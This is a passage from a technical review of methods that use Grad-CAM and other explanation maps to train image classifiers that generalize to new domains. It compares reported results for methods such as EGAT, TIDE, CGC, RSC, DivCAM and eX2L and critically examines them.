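Several of the same researchers later developed EGAT, which trains the Grad-CAM map to match a much simpler target, a greyscale copy of the input image (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*). They reason that brightness and contrast often follow the outlines of objects. This is a form of image reconstruction, so it has the same problem with dark objects on bright backgrounds, such as a crow on snow.

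EGAT combines this target with adversarial training, which exposes a network to small changes in the image that an algorithm has chosen to raise the loss. Let x′ be the altered image and Φ the Grad-CAM map. The adversarial part of the loss is:

KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) + 0.2 × ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖₂

KL measures how far apart the two sets of class probabilities are, so this term penalises changes in both the prediction and the map. The total loss is the sum of the classification loss, the cross-entropy between the map and the grey image, a mixup loss like ALIGN's, and half of the KL term.

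Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each VLCS domain and tested it on the other three. EGAT beat ERM in 11 of the 12 pairs and raised average accuracy from 61.5% to 65.9%. The exception was training on Caltech101 and testing on VOC2007, where accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.6%.

The gain is larger than ALIGN's only because the baselines differ. Both methods average 65.9% on these 12 pairs, but ERM scored 64.6% in the ALIGN experiments, with a smaller network. Some of the EGAT paper's comparisons with other methods are also unreliable. For example, the paper lists the same DRE score, 34.75%, for training on SUN09 and testing on Caltech101 as for the reverse, which looks like a copying error.

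The experiments that remove one loss at a time use only images from the training domain, so it's unclear how much the grey target contributes in new domains. On LabelMe, removing the target lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.7% to 74.1%. Accuracy on adversarially altered images stayed at 55.7%, compared with 4.2% for ERM, so the resistance to attacks on LabelMe seems to come from adversarial training.

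### What happens when EGAT's map or target changes

Chen and colleagues also measured how accuracy in new domains changed with the explanation method and the quality of the target. Their table's caption lists VOC2007 as the training domain, but VOC2007 is also one of the test domains, and the baseline figures match those for training on Caltech101.

| Version | LabelMe (%) | SUN09 (%) | VOC2007 (%) |
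|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.11 | 34.66 | 48.01 |
| EGAT with Grad-CAM | 38.15 | 39.04 | 46.59 |
| EGAT with SmoothGrad | 40.51 | 44.50 | 50.20 |
| EGAT with Integrated Gradients | 35.79 | 42.44 | 50.94 |
| EGAT with Finer-CAM | 38.49 | 44.44 | 45.16 |
| Grad-CAM, heavy noise added to target | 36.86 | 37.42 | 40.96 |
| Grad-CAM, human-labelled target | 40.19 | 45.44 | 56.80 |

SmoothGrad averages the input gradients of several noisy copies of an image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image, such as a black one, to the real image. Finer-CAM is related to Grad-CAM. Replacing Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad raised accuracy in all three domains, by an average of 3.8 points.

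Chen and colleagues think less noisy maps explain the improvement. Resolution is another possible reason, because SmoothGrad gives a value for every pixel and can match a detailed grey image far better than Grad-CAM's 7 × 7 grid can. Grad-CAM, the method's default, was the weakest choice on average.

The quality of the target mattered even more. Human-labelled targets raised average accuracy from 41.3% to 47.5%, which is good evidence that the content of a mask can affect accuracy in new domains. Very mild noise made almost no difference, while heavy noise lowered average accuracy to 38.4%. That is still above ERM's 36.9%, so part of EGAT's advantage probably comes from its other losses.

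EGAT gives a bad target the same weight as a good one. Chen and colleagues suggest lowering the weight of the map loss when the network is uncertain about an altered image, but this would miss cases where the network is confidently wrong. They offer two explanations for EGAT's failures. Maps may be unreliable in cluttered scenes, and the features that identify a class may differ between domains. In the second case, keeping the map stable could tie the network to features that don't transfer.

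Their proof of better stability in new domains also assumes that only the background changes. It treats the explanation map as the gradient of the output with respect to the image. A Grad-CAM map isn't this gradient, so the proof doesn't cover the version of EGAT that produced the main results.

### Masks of object parts

A mask of a whole bird doesn't distinguish its beak from its feathers. TIDE uses separate masks for such parts, because they often survive a change of style. A sketch of a cat, for example, usually has whiskers and ears even though it has no realistic fur.

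Agarwal and colleagues make the masks in four steps:

1. The language model GPT-3.5 lists distinctive parts for each class, such as whiskers, ears and eyes for a cat.
2. The image generator Stable Diffusion draws one example of each class. Its attention maps show where it drew each part.
3. Another method matches the generator's internal features between this example and real images, which transfers the part masks to the training images.
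4. The researchers train an ordinary classifier and keep only the parts that its Grad-CAM maps cover well.

The network learns to predict both the class and its parts, so it can produce a Grad-CAM map for each part. Let S_k be the map for part k, G_k its mask and F the network's feature maps. Two losses use the masks:

- map alignment: the average of ‖S_k − G_k‖² over the parts
- contrastive loss: max(0, distance(a, p) − distance(a, n) + 1)

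In the contrastive loss, a is a list of numbers made by summing F over the region of one part, such as a cat's ears. The list p comes from the same part in an altered copy of the image, and n comes from a different part in another image. The loss pulls a towards p and pushes it away from n, so that ears have similar features in every style.

TIDE trains a ResNet-18 on one domain and tests it on the other three. Averaged over the four possible training domains, it scored 80.0% on PACS, compared with 49.4% for ERM and 71.9% for the best earlier method. On VLCS it scored 77.1%, compared with 59.1% for ERM. These gains are far larger than those of ALIGN or EGAT, but adding the losses one at a time on PACS shows that map alignment did very little:

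| Training method | Average accuracy on PACS (%) |
|---|---|
| Class labels only | 49.35 |
| Part labels added | 49.71 |
| Map alignment added | 49.93 |
| Contrastive loss added | 73.67 |
| Correction at test time added | 80.02 |

The contrastive loss uses the part masks directly, without Grad-CAM, so the masks may be very useful even though training the maps to match them gained only 0.2 points. Some of the contrastive loss's benefit could also come from its altered images, which the researchers make by blurring, reducing the number of colours and extracting edges. Edge images look a lot like sketches, which are one of the test domains.

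Agarwal and colleagues justify map alignment by arguing that test-time correction needs accurate part maps. This is plausible, but they don't report how well the correction works without map alignment.

### Correcting predictions with part maps

During training, TIDE stores a signature for each part, which is the average of that part's features over the training images. It then checks each test image as follows:

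1. Predict the class and compute a Grad-CAM map for each of its parts.
2. Add up the network's features over the highlighted regions and compare the result with the stored signatures.
3. Accept the prediction if they are close enough.
4. Otherwise, hide the region that led to the prediction and classify the image again, up to ten times.

For example, the network might classify a person as a guitar because of the person's legs. The regions it highlights as strings and knobs should fail to match the signatures of real strings and knobs, so TIDE hides the legs and classifies the image again.

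When TIDE was trained on photographs and tested on sketches, this correction raised accuracy from 74.8% to 82.3%. TIDE accepted its first prediction for 72.2% of the sketches, and 93.8% of those predictions were right. It applied the correction to the other 27.8%, which raised the share it got right from about a quarter to 52.5%.

An error in the part masks can spread through the whole method. If the transfer step places the mask for a bird's beak on a branch, the map target, the contrastive features and the beak's signature all include the branch. The filter in the last step of mask-making may not remove the error, because it keeps regions that an ordinary classifier relies on. If that classifier uses branches as a shortcut, the misplaced mask is more likely to pass the filter.

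The check can also fail when the masks are good. The supplement to *TIDE* shows a sketch of an elephant that the network classified as a guitar. The lines on the trunk resembled strings and the dotted eyes resembled knobs, and both matched the signatures for those guitar parts closely enough for TIDE to accept the prediction. TIDE also accepted "person" for a cartoon house with features that looked like eyes and lips.

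## Making maps agree across versions of an image and across networks

Flipping a photograph of a gull doesn't change its label, but it should flip the Grad-CAM map. Adding noise shouldn't move the map. A loss can therefore compare the maps of two versions of an image without a mask, and it can also compare the maps that two networks produce for the same image. Training for either kind of agreement has come with higher accuracy on images from new domains, but much of the gain seems to come from other parts of the training.

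### Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency

Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, turn this idea into a method called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). It does the following with each image in a batch:

1. Compute the Grad-CAM map of the original image for the class that the network ranks highest.
2. Make an altered copy of the image by randomly scaling, cropping and flipping it.
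3. Compute the altered copy's map for the same class, even if the network now ranks another class higher.
4. Scale, crop and flip the original's map in the same way, so that the two maps line up.
5. Reward similarity between these two maps, and penalise similarity between the original's map and those of the other altered images in the batch.

The two aligned maps of one image are a positive pair, and maps of different images are negative pairs. Let aᵢ be the aligned map of original image i, and bᵢ the map of its altered copy. The loss for image i is:

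Lᵢ = −log [exp(sim(aᵢ, bᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(aᵢ, bⱼ)/τ)]

The sum runs over the whole batch, including image i. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two maps with the same pattern and 0 for two that don't overlap. The constant τ, which is 0.5 in the experiments, controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity.

Suppose a batch has two images, and one shows a gull in the top-left cell of a 2 × 2 map. A horizontal flip moves the gull to the top-right cell, so the aligned map is [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. If the network highlights the gull in the flipped copy and a different cell in the other image, the loss is 0.13. If it highlights the wrong cell in the flipped copy, the loss is 0.69.

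The negative pairs keep the network from lowering the loss by spreading its maps evenly over every image. Such maps would be perfectly consistent, but the negative pairs would then match as well as the positive one, and the loss would again be 0.69. Pillai and colleagues confirmed the need for negative pairs by training a ResNet-50 without them. Only 39.8% of the heat in its maps fell inside the boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, compared with 71.8% with negative pairs and 54.8% after ordinary training.

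But negative pairs can also penalise correct maps. If two photographs both show a gull in the centre, their maps should look alike, and the loss still pushes them apart. (Matching maps to a class prototype does the opposite.)

### Better maps but lower accuracy

Pillai and colleagues trained the networks on ImageNet and also tested them on UnRel, which contains photographs of objects in unusual situations, such as a person riding a giraffe. Of their experiments, the UnRel test comes closest to testing the networks on new domains.

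| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Accuracy, CGC (%) | Heat inside boxes, ordinary training (%) | Heat inside boxes, CGC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 74.6 | 54.8 | 71.8 |
| UnRel | 40.7 | 38.3 | 51.7 | 74.2 |

With CGC, accuracy on UnRel fell by 2.4 points, even though much more of the heat lay on the objects. CGC should have helped most on UnRel if it had made the network rely less on misleading surroundings.

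The network may also have changed less than its Grad-CAM maps suggest. When Pillai and colleagues drew the maps with a different method, contrastive top-down attention, the share of heat inside the boxes rose only from 74.8% to 75.5%.

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), a study of CGC on brain scans, points out that heat inside a box doesn't measure consistency either. Pillai and colleagues measured consistency directly by computing the CGC loss on new ImageNet photographs in batches of 32. The loss fell from 3.15 to 2.64. With τ at 0.5, a network that gave every image the same map would score 3.47, and the best possible score is 1.65. So the maps became more consistent but remained far from perfect.

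Most of the lost accuracy may come from some difference between the two training procedures other than the map loss. With a ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.0% when the map loss had a weight of λ = 0.01, even though the maps hardly changed. Raising the weight to λ = 1 lowered accuracy only slightly more, to 66.4%.

CGC raised accuracy on tasks with little data or very similar classes. It gained 1.4 points on 200 bird species and 2.1 points on aircraft models. With only five training images per bird species, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 55.2%. The loss doesn't need labels, so CGC can also use unlabelled images in training. When only 1% of ImageNet was labelled, using the unlabelled images this way raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.2%. These are useful gains, but the test images came from the same datasets as the training images.

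*Explainable Models with Consistent Interpretations* (Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2021) describes an earlier method that puts a photograph in a 2 × 2 grid with three photographs of other classes. If the photograph shows a keyboard, the network is trained to keep the "keyboard" map unchanged in that quarter of the grid and blank in the other three. Training a ResNet-50 this way cut the heat on the other photographs from 21.5% to 7.4%, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.4%. Each photograph keeps its own background, so a gull photographed on water still appears with the water.

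### Repairing a network for corrupted photographs

AR2, the method from Zhang and colleagues that trains on maps without a ReLU, starts with a network that has already finished its training. It keeps a frozen copy as a reference and alternates between two stages:

- **Map matching:** train the convolutional layers so that the maps of a clean image and its corrupted copy both match the reference network's map of the clean image.
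- **Fine-tuning:** train on both images with the ordinary classification loss.

Let M_c be the map for class c from the network under repair, R_c the reference network's map, x the clean image and x′ the corrupted one. The map-matching loss adds up the following over the classes that the network ranks highest for either image:

MSE(M_c(x), R_c(x)) + α × MSE(M_c(x′), R_c(x))

The weight α is 1 for CIFAR and 0.8 for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues also tried matching the clean and corrupted maps directly to each other, but using a fixed reference worked better.

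AR2 was tested on 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The table shows mean corruption error (lower is better), which compares a network's error with that of a standard reference network and can exceed 100%.

| Test set | Original network (%) | Fine-tuning only (%) | Best earlier method tested (%) | AR2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
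| CIFAR-10-C | 94.2 | 82.0 | 40.5 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 73.2 | 69.2 | 61.3 | 48.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 76.4 | not reported | 64.1 | 54.0 |

The repairs cost little accuracy on clean photographs. On ImageNet, the ordinary error rate was 23.9% before repair and between 23.8% and 24.5% afterwards.

The comparison with earlier methods gives AR2 an advantage, however, because Zhang and colleagues repaired a separate network for each type of corruption and tested it on that same type. The training images had only the middle level of severity, but a user would still have to know which corruption to expect. AugMix, the earlier method in the ImageNet-C comparison, uses one network for all 15 types.

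Fine-tuning alone is a fairer comparison, but its settings may have been poor. On CIFAR-100, it raised the error on clean images from 27.4% to 31.7%, while AR2, which includes fine-tuning, averaged 26.6%.

Even if map matching explains the gain, it may work by making the class scores agree rather than the locations the maps highlight. A ResNet's class score depends only on the sum of the cells in that class's map and the bias. If AR2 compares unscaled maps, a perfect match therefore also gives the corrupted image the same scores that the reference network gave the clean one. Training the network to match those scores without any maps might achieve much of the same improvement, but Zhang and colleagues don't report testing this.

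A repair for one corruption rarely raised the error on other corruptions by much. The error rose in 7 of 210 combinations on CIFAR-10-C and in 72 of 210 on ImageNet-C, where the average increase was 0.84 points. None of these tests uses images from a new domain.

### Using corruptions to prepare for new domains

Cugu, Mancini and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Consistency on Visual Corruptions for Single-Source Domain Generalization*, tested a similar idea on unseen domains. Their method, ACVC, gives each training image one of 22 random corruptions. Some add fog, blur or noise, and one removes most of the colour and texture while leaving shapes recognisable. A ResNet-18 learns to classify both versions, with two added losses on its class activation maps:

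- **Agreement:** the maps of the two versions for the true class should match.
- **Absent classes:** the maps for the three wrong classes that the network ranks highest should be flat, because those classes aren't in the picture.

Before comparing the maps, ACVC applies a softmax across the cells of each map so that their values add up to 1. The agreement loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the resulting distributions, which measures how far apart they are.

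Cugu and colleagues trained on photographs and tested on other kinds of image, including drawings and paintings. DomainNet, the largest collection they used, has 345 classes. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domains:

| Training images and test domains | Ordinary training (%) | Corruptions only (%) | Corruptions and map losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS photographs, three test domains | 33.3 | 47.1 | 48.2 |
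| MS COCO photographs, six test domains | 52.4 | 58.6 | 60.0 |
| DomainNet photographs, five test domains | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.9 |

The corruptions alone account for 82% to 93% of each gain. On PACS, the map losses added 1.1 points, but ACVC's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across runs. The 1.4 points they added on the MS COCO test are more convincing, because the standard deviations there were only 0.7 points without the map losses and 0.3 with them.

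The agreement loss doesn't reliably improve accuracy by itself. Adding only this loss to the corruptions raised accuracy on the MS COCO test by 1.1 points but lowered it on PACS by 0.6 points. The loss on absent classes, used without the agreement loss, also raised accuracy on MS COCO but lowered it on PACS by 4.1 points. Accuracy improved on both tests only when the two losses were combined.

Cugu and colleagues also replaced the agreement target with human-drawn outlines on MS COCO. Accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 60.0% when the target was another version of the network's own map. They think the outlines did worse because an outline spreads the target over the whole object, which penalises a map that concentrates on one distinctive part.

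*MetaDefa* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) combines map agreement with altering the background. It uses a mask to keep the object and replaces everything else with a patch from an image of another class. A network therefore can't rely on the original background to classify the altered image.

A ResNet-18 was trained on photographs from a DSLR camera and tested on images from other sources, such as webcams and Amazon. Average accuracy rose from 86.1% to 88.9% on Office-Caltech-10, which has ten classes, and from 69.2% to 73.1% on Office31, which has 31.

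Adding the agreement loss to the classification loss seems to contribute 0.5 points on Office-Caltech-10 and 2.0 points on Office31. But the starting figures are identical to those for a network trained without altered images. If they come from that network, these gains include the effect of the new backgrounds. MetaDefa also needs masks, so it loses the main practical advantage of map agreement.

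### Training a student to copy a teacher's map

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the class probabilities of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, also train it to reproduce the teacher's map:

total loss = distillation loss + λ × (1 − sim(teacher's map, student's map))

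The distillation loss measures the difference between the two networks' probabilities. Both maps are for the class the teacher ranks highest, and sim is again cosine similarity.

In the harsher version of Waterbirds, every training bird is on its usual background, so a teacher that relies on the bird and a student that relies on the background can give nearly the same probabilities. Their maps would still differ, so the teacher's map could give the student useful information that the probabilities lack. The map then acts much like a mask from another model.

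The teacher in this experiment was a ResNet-50 that Rao and colleagues had guided with boxes around the birds. It scored 99.0% on birds in their usual surroundings and 61.2% on the combinations absent from training. The students got these accuracies on the absent combinations:

| Student network | Matching probabilities (%) | Matching probabilities and maps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5 | 32.2 |
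| EfficientNet | 27.5 | 37.8 |
| MobileNet | 22.3 | 36.0 |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1 | 37.0 |

Matching the maps added 10 to 14 points, but every student still did worse than random guessing, which would score 50%. The background in these images is associated with the wrong class, so the students were still relying on the background more often than the bird. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues chose between training runs using validation images that included the new combinations, so the results might be worse without access to such images.

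On ImageNet, the maps helped mainly when training images were scarce. With 50 images per class, they raised a ResNet-18 student's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9%. With the full training set, accuracy was 71.8% with or without the maps.

Training a student network to copy only its teacher's probabilities is a poor way to pass on resistance to shortcuts. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) distilled teachers trained with several methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts, using text datasets and two image datasets, including Waterbirds. The students were generally more vulnerable to shortcuts than their teachers, and they were no more accurate on shifted data than similar networks trained without a teacher. Using a larger teacher didn't reliably help.

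### A network can be consistently wrong

Suppose a photograph shows a gull at the top left and water along the bottom. A network that relies on the gull has the map [[1, 0], [0, 0]], and a network that relies on the water has [[0, 0], [1, 1]]. If the photograph is flipped horizontally and each network keeps relying on the same thing, their maps become [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [1, 1]]. Once aligned, each network's two maps have a cosine similarity of 1, so an agreement loss would not change either network.

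Requiring maps to agree could even favour reliance on the water. Heavy blur might make a small gull unrecognisable while a large area of water still looks like water, so the network that relies on the water would have the more consistent maps.

Negative pairs don't solve this, because water appears in different places in different photographs. One of Pillai and colleagues' examples may show the problem. For a photograph of a dogsled, the ordinary network's map highlights the sled, while the CGC network's map highlights a dog. Dogs usually appear with dogsleds, so a network can rely on dogs consistently and still fail on a photograph of a sled without them.

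A frozen reference network can preserve the same mistake. If the original network relies on water, AR2 trains the repaired network to keep focusing on the water in noisy and blurred images.

Training a good student network to match a teacher's maps can make it worse. If the teacher's map highlights only the water in a photo and the student's highlights only the gull, their cosine similarity is 0 and the map loss is at its maximum of 1. The student can reduce the loss to 0 by switching to the water. A loss that only rewards agreement can't discourage a known shortcut the way a penalty that forces maps apart can.

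In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) found that students can inherit a bias even without a map loss. They trained a student to classify gender from face photographs, using data chosen to make it about equally accurate for each race. Its teacher was more accurate overall but did relatively badly on one race. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy but helped less for that race, which made the student less fair. In a separate test on ImageNet, distillation also moved students' Grad-CAM maps closer to their teachers' maps, whether or not the teachers' maps were correct.

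Students can inherit useful abilities in the same way. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on grey digits, digits with coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto photographs, then distilled it into a student using only the grey digits. The student became better at classifying the other two kinds, though it had not been trained on them.

Making maps agree across versions of an image is more promising when the alteration disrupts the shortcut. Replacing the background removes the water behind a gull, and removing colour and texture disrupts shortcuts based on them. This may be why Cugu and colleagues' corruptions helped most on PACS sketches, where they raised accuracy from 25.8% to 43.8% before any map loss was added. But these alterations also make the shortcut less useful for classification, so training on the altered images can discourage the network from using it without comparing any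 maps.

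## Using maps to push the network off features it relies on

Removing colour from photographs or replacing their backgrounds takes away a shortcut, but someone has to decide in advance what to remove. Training can instead use the network's own gradients or Grad-CAM map to find the features it relies on most and hide them. It can also use a second network, trained on the shortcut, and penalise the first when their maps overlap. Hiding the strongest features produced large gains on PACS at first, but the gains disappeared under stricter testing. Keeping the two networks' maps apart has looked better on one hard benchmark, though it requires a confounder label for every training image.

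### Muting the strongest features

The simplest version doesn't need a map at all. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, call it Representation Self-Challenging (RSC). It has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the true class's score with respect to the last layer's feature maps.
2. Set the features with the largest gradients to zero.
3. Classify the image from what remains, and update the weights with the ordinary classification loss.

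If a network recognises cats by their round faces, muting that feature should make it learn ears and body shape as well. The method uses no explanation loss or extra labels.

RSC can mute either cells or whole feature maps. It ranks the 49 cells of a ResNet-18's last layer by averaging the gradient over the 512 feature maps, and ranks the feature maps by averaging over the cells. The final method uses both rankings, mutes the top third, and leaves two thirds of the images in each batch unchanged.

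Huang and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing what to mute, using a ResNet-18 on PACS:

| What training mutes | Accuracy on sketches (%) | Average over four domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.6 | 79.9 |
| Random features | 74.4 | 81.2 |
| Features with the highest values | 76.7 | 82.9 |
| Features with the largest gradients (RSC) | 80.9 | 85.2 |

Random muting accounts for only a quarter of the gain, so which features are muted seems to matter. However, Huang and colleagues chose the share of features to mute by comparing accuracy on the test domains, where accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 84.0% depending on the share.

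The gain was also smaller in an independent replication. Robin Schmidt ran the official code five times for the thesis *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* and got an average of 83.1%, not the reported 85.2%. With a ResNet-50 and settings chosen on the training domains, RSC scored 85.2% and ERM 85.5%.

Schmidt also found a problem with ranking cells in a ResNet. Each feature map's gradient is the same in every cell, so averaging over the feature maps gives all 49 cells the same value and they can't be ranked. The official code avoids this by using gradients from the previous convolutional layer, a step the paper doesn't mention.

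Ranking whole feature maps has a related weakness. The ranking depends only on the linear layer's weights, so at any point in training RSC mutes the same feature maps for every image of a class. In a photograph of a gull in a bamboo forest, it may mute the feature map for ripples, which is hardly active there.

Huang and colleagues support RSC with a bound on the error in new domains. The bound treats the features as fixed and assumes one classifier is best in every domain. It is useful only if muting barely raises the error of the best classifier RSC could learn, which is plausible when an object has several distinctive parts. They also show that, with a small enough learning rate, the gap between the training loss with and without muting shrinks, and on PACS this happened after the first epoch. But a shrinking gap only means that the network can classify the training images without the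 muted features, and the features it uses instead could also be shortcuts.

### DivCAM: muting the brightest cells of the map

A Grad-CAM map does take account of whether a pattern appears in the image. Schmidt's method, Diversified Class Activation Maps (DivCAM), therefore uses the map to choose which cells to mute:

1. Compute the Grad-CAM map for the true class.
2. Find the brightest cells, between 20% and 50% of the map depending on the settings.
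3. Set those cells to zero in every feature map.
4. Undo the muting for images that the network doesn't yet classify confidently.
5. Classify the images and update the network with the ordinary loss.

Muting every image from the start would prevent the network from learning the most useful features. This is why the method includes step 4 and an optional schedule that mutes a growing share of each batch as training goes on. In one of Schmidt's examples, the map for a giraffe highlights the neck at first and the torso by the end.

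Whether this helps in a new domain depends on which features the network was using. Suppose a gull fills the top-left cell of a 2 × 2 map and water fills the bottom row. If the map is [[2, 0], [3, 3]], muting the brightest half removes the water, so the network has to use the gull. But if the map is [[4, 0], [1, 1]], muting the brightest quarter removes the gull, so the network has to use the water. DivCAM can't distinguish these cases because it has no information about which feature is the shortcut.

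Schmidt tested DivCAM with the schedule on five datasets, including Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles. The networks were ResNet-50s, with settings chosen on the training domains:

| Dataset | ERM (%) | RSC (%) | DivCAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.4 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 46.6 | 48.0 |
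| DomainNet | 40.9 | 38.9 | 40.7 |
| Average | 63.3 | 62.7 | 63.4 |

DivCAM is better than RSC on average but about equal to ERM. Its best result is on new camera locations, where its 1.9-point gain over ERM is about as large as the uncertainty in ERM's score. When the test domain was used to choose settings, ERM scored higher there, at 53.0% compared with 51.3% for DivCAM.

DivCAM looked much stronger in a separate PACS test with a ResNet-18 and a tuned learning-rate schedule, scoring 84.1% compared with 79.1% for an ordinary network from an earlier paper. Schmidt warns against reading much into such comparisons, having found that tuning the schedule alone could raise accuracy more than switching to a better method.

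The muting schedule isn't clearly useful either. Schmidt tried it with six ways of choosing which images to mute, and average accuracy rose in three, fell in two and stayed the same in one. With a ResNet-50, DivCAM averaged 85.4% on PACS with or without the schedule. Schmidt's ablations also don't include a run that mutes random cells, so they don't show whether choosing cells with the Grad-CAM map works better than choosing them at random.

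*MaskTune* (2022) applies a similar idea to an already trained network. It hides the regions of each training image that an explanation map marks as most important, then trains for one more epoch with a small learning rate. Longer training or a larger learning rate made the network forget useful features it had learned.

### Schmidt's negative results

If DivCAM depends on good maps, improving the maps should improve its accuracy. Schmidt tried two techniques from research on locating objects:

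- Threshold average pooling averages only the cells of a feature map that exceed a set fraction of its maximum, so that a small bright region counts for more.
- Flat maps for wrong classes are the aim of an added loss, much like the loss on absent classes that Cugu and colleagues later used.

Schmidt also tried two ways of removing information about the domain. One uses CDANN to make maps from different domains harder to tell apart. The other adds a loss on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which here measures the distance between the average features of two domains.

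These are the average accuracies on PACS with a ResNet-50:

| Version | Settings chosen on training domains (%) | Settings chosen on the test domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DivCAM with schedule | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| With threshold average pooling | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| With flat maps for wrong classes | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| With CDANN on the maps | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| With MMD on the features | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| CDANN on the maps, without muting | 83.2 | 86.6 |

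Every addition lowered average accuracy when the settings were chosen using only the training domains. The averages also combine gains in some domains with losses in others. For example, flattening the maps for wrong classes raised accuracy on art from 86.2% to 87.2% but lowered it on sketches from 79.2% to 71.7%.

Threshold average pooling beat plain DivCAM by 0.4 points when the settings were chosen using the test domain, so a paper that reported only those results could have presented it as an improvement. Some other additions scored higher than plain DivCAM on individual domains, but not on average.

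### eX2L: a second network for the confounder

Muting removes whatever features the network uses most, good or bad. A more selective penalty requires the shortcut's location, which a classifier trained to recognise the shortcut can provide.

*Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020) applied an early form of this idea to photographs with several labelled objects. If one object nearly always appears with another, a network may learn to detect the first from the pixels of the second. The method penalises overlap between the two objects' class activation maps. However, the network can reduce this penalty by shifting the maps away from both objects, so an extra term keeps each map close to the one from a separately trained network. The method sometimes lowered accuracy on objects in their usual context, possibly because the pixels around the other object held useful information. The replication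 study *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021) applies the map losses only to images where the objects appear together.

eX2L, the method from Medina and colleagues, uses two complete networks. On Waterbirds, a label classifier learns to recognise the bird and a confounder classifier learns to recognise the background. For each image, the code computes one Grad-CAM map for the true bird class and another for the true background. The total loss is:

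classification loss for the label + λ_c × classification loss for the confounder + λ_sim × similarity of the two maps

Training minimises this sum by updating both networks, with the Grad-CAM gradients detached. The confounder's map can therefore move away from the label's map instead of the other way round. eX2L has no term that keeps the confounder's map in place. It only requires the confounder's network to still classify the background correctly.

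Medina and colleagues screened 11 measures of similarity and tested five of them fully. The most successful overall was the negative mean absolute error (MAE):

similarity = −(1/n) Σ |label map − confounder map|

The sum runs over the n cells of the maps. This measure is lowest when one map is fully bright wherever the other is dark, which is stricter than requiring no overlap. It can also push in the wrong direction. If a cell showing water has a value of 0.6 in the label map and 0.5 in the confounder map, raising the label map's value makes the maps less similar, so the loss would reward the label classifier for putting more heat on the water. Cosine similarity and soft Dice, two of the other measures, score the overlap, so they are already zero when the bright areas don't overlap.

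### eX2L's results

Medina and colleagues compared eX2L with two established methods. GroupDRO, from Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds paper, concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. DANN trains features that don't reveal the domain. The tests included CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair and the confounder is gender. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50, with the standard deviation over three runs:

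| Test set | ERM (%) | GroupDRO (%) | DANN (%) | eX2L with MAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 23.68 ± 21.1 | 85.95 ± 1.2 | 85.41 ± 0.8 | 87.45 ± 0.6 |
| Coloured MNIST | 25.11 ± 2.5 | 63.79 ± 3.5 | 66.42 ± 1.6 | 67.63 ± 1.4 |
| CelebA | 39.63 ± 2.6 | 84.07 ± 0.6 | 80.93 ± 2.2 | 82.59 ± 2.0 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, easy | 84.12 ± 2.0 | 90.32 ± 1.0 | 87.55 ± 1.2 | 88.05 ± 1.1 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many, hard | 54.91 ± 2.5 | 54.40 ± 1.4 | 55.41 ± 9.3 | 66.31 ± 8.7 |

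The result in the last row is by far the most impressive, but chance could explain much of it. With three runs per method, eX2L leads ERM by about 2.2 standard errors and DANN by about 1.5.

Results on this test depended heavily on the similarity measure. Cosine similarity gave 64.3%, soft Dice 54.1%, structural similarity 46.1% and Jensen–Shannon distance 38.0%, so three of the five versions did worse than ERM. On CelebA, cosine similarity did better than MAE and matched GroupDRO's 84.07%. Medina and colleagues recommend choosing the measure to suit the confounder, which means testing several measures on validation images with confounder labels.

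They also conclude that eX2L benefits from stronger networks. On the hard Spawrious test with ConvNeXt-Base, a larger and more modern network, worst-group accuracy was 50.4% for eX2L, 47.7% for GroupDRO and 34.4% for ERM. But eX2L's score was 16 points lower than with the ResNet-50, and its lead over GroupDRO fell from 11.9 points to 2.8. With AlexNet, an old and much weaker network, all three methods scored below 4%.

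### How much comes from the sampling

eX2L doesn't draw its training images at random. It samples every combination of class and confounder equally often, so a batch of Waterbirds images contains as many waterbirds on land as on water. The background then no longer predicts the label within the batch, even without any maps.

The screening experiments show how important this is. They used the same map penalties with random and with equal group sampling, and measured worst-group accuracy on validation images:

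| Sampling | Waterbirds, range over 11 measures (%) | Coloured MNIST, range over 11 measures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.8–53.4 | 0.0–22.4 |
| Equal groups | 79.7–85.7 | 55.2–67.8 |

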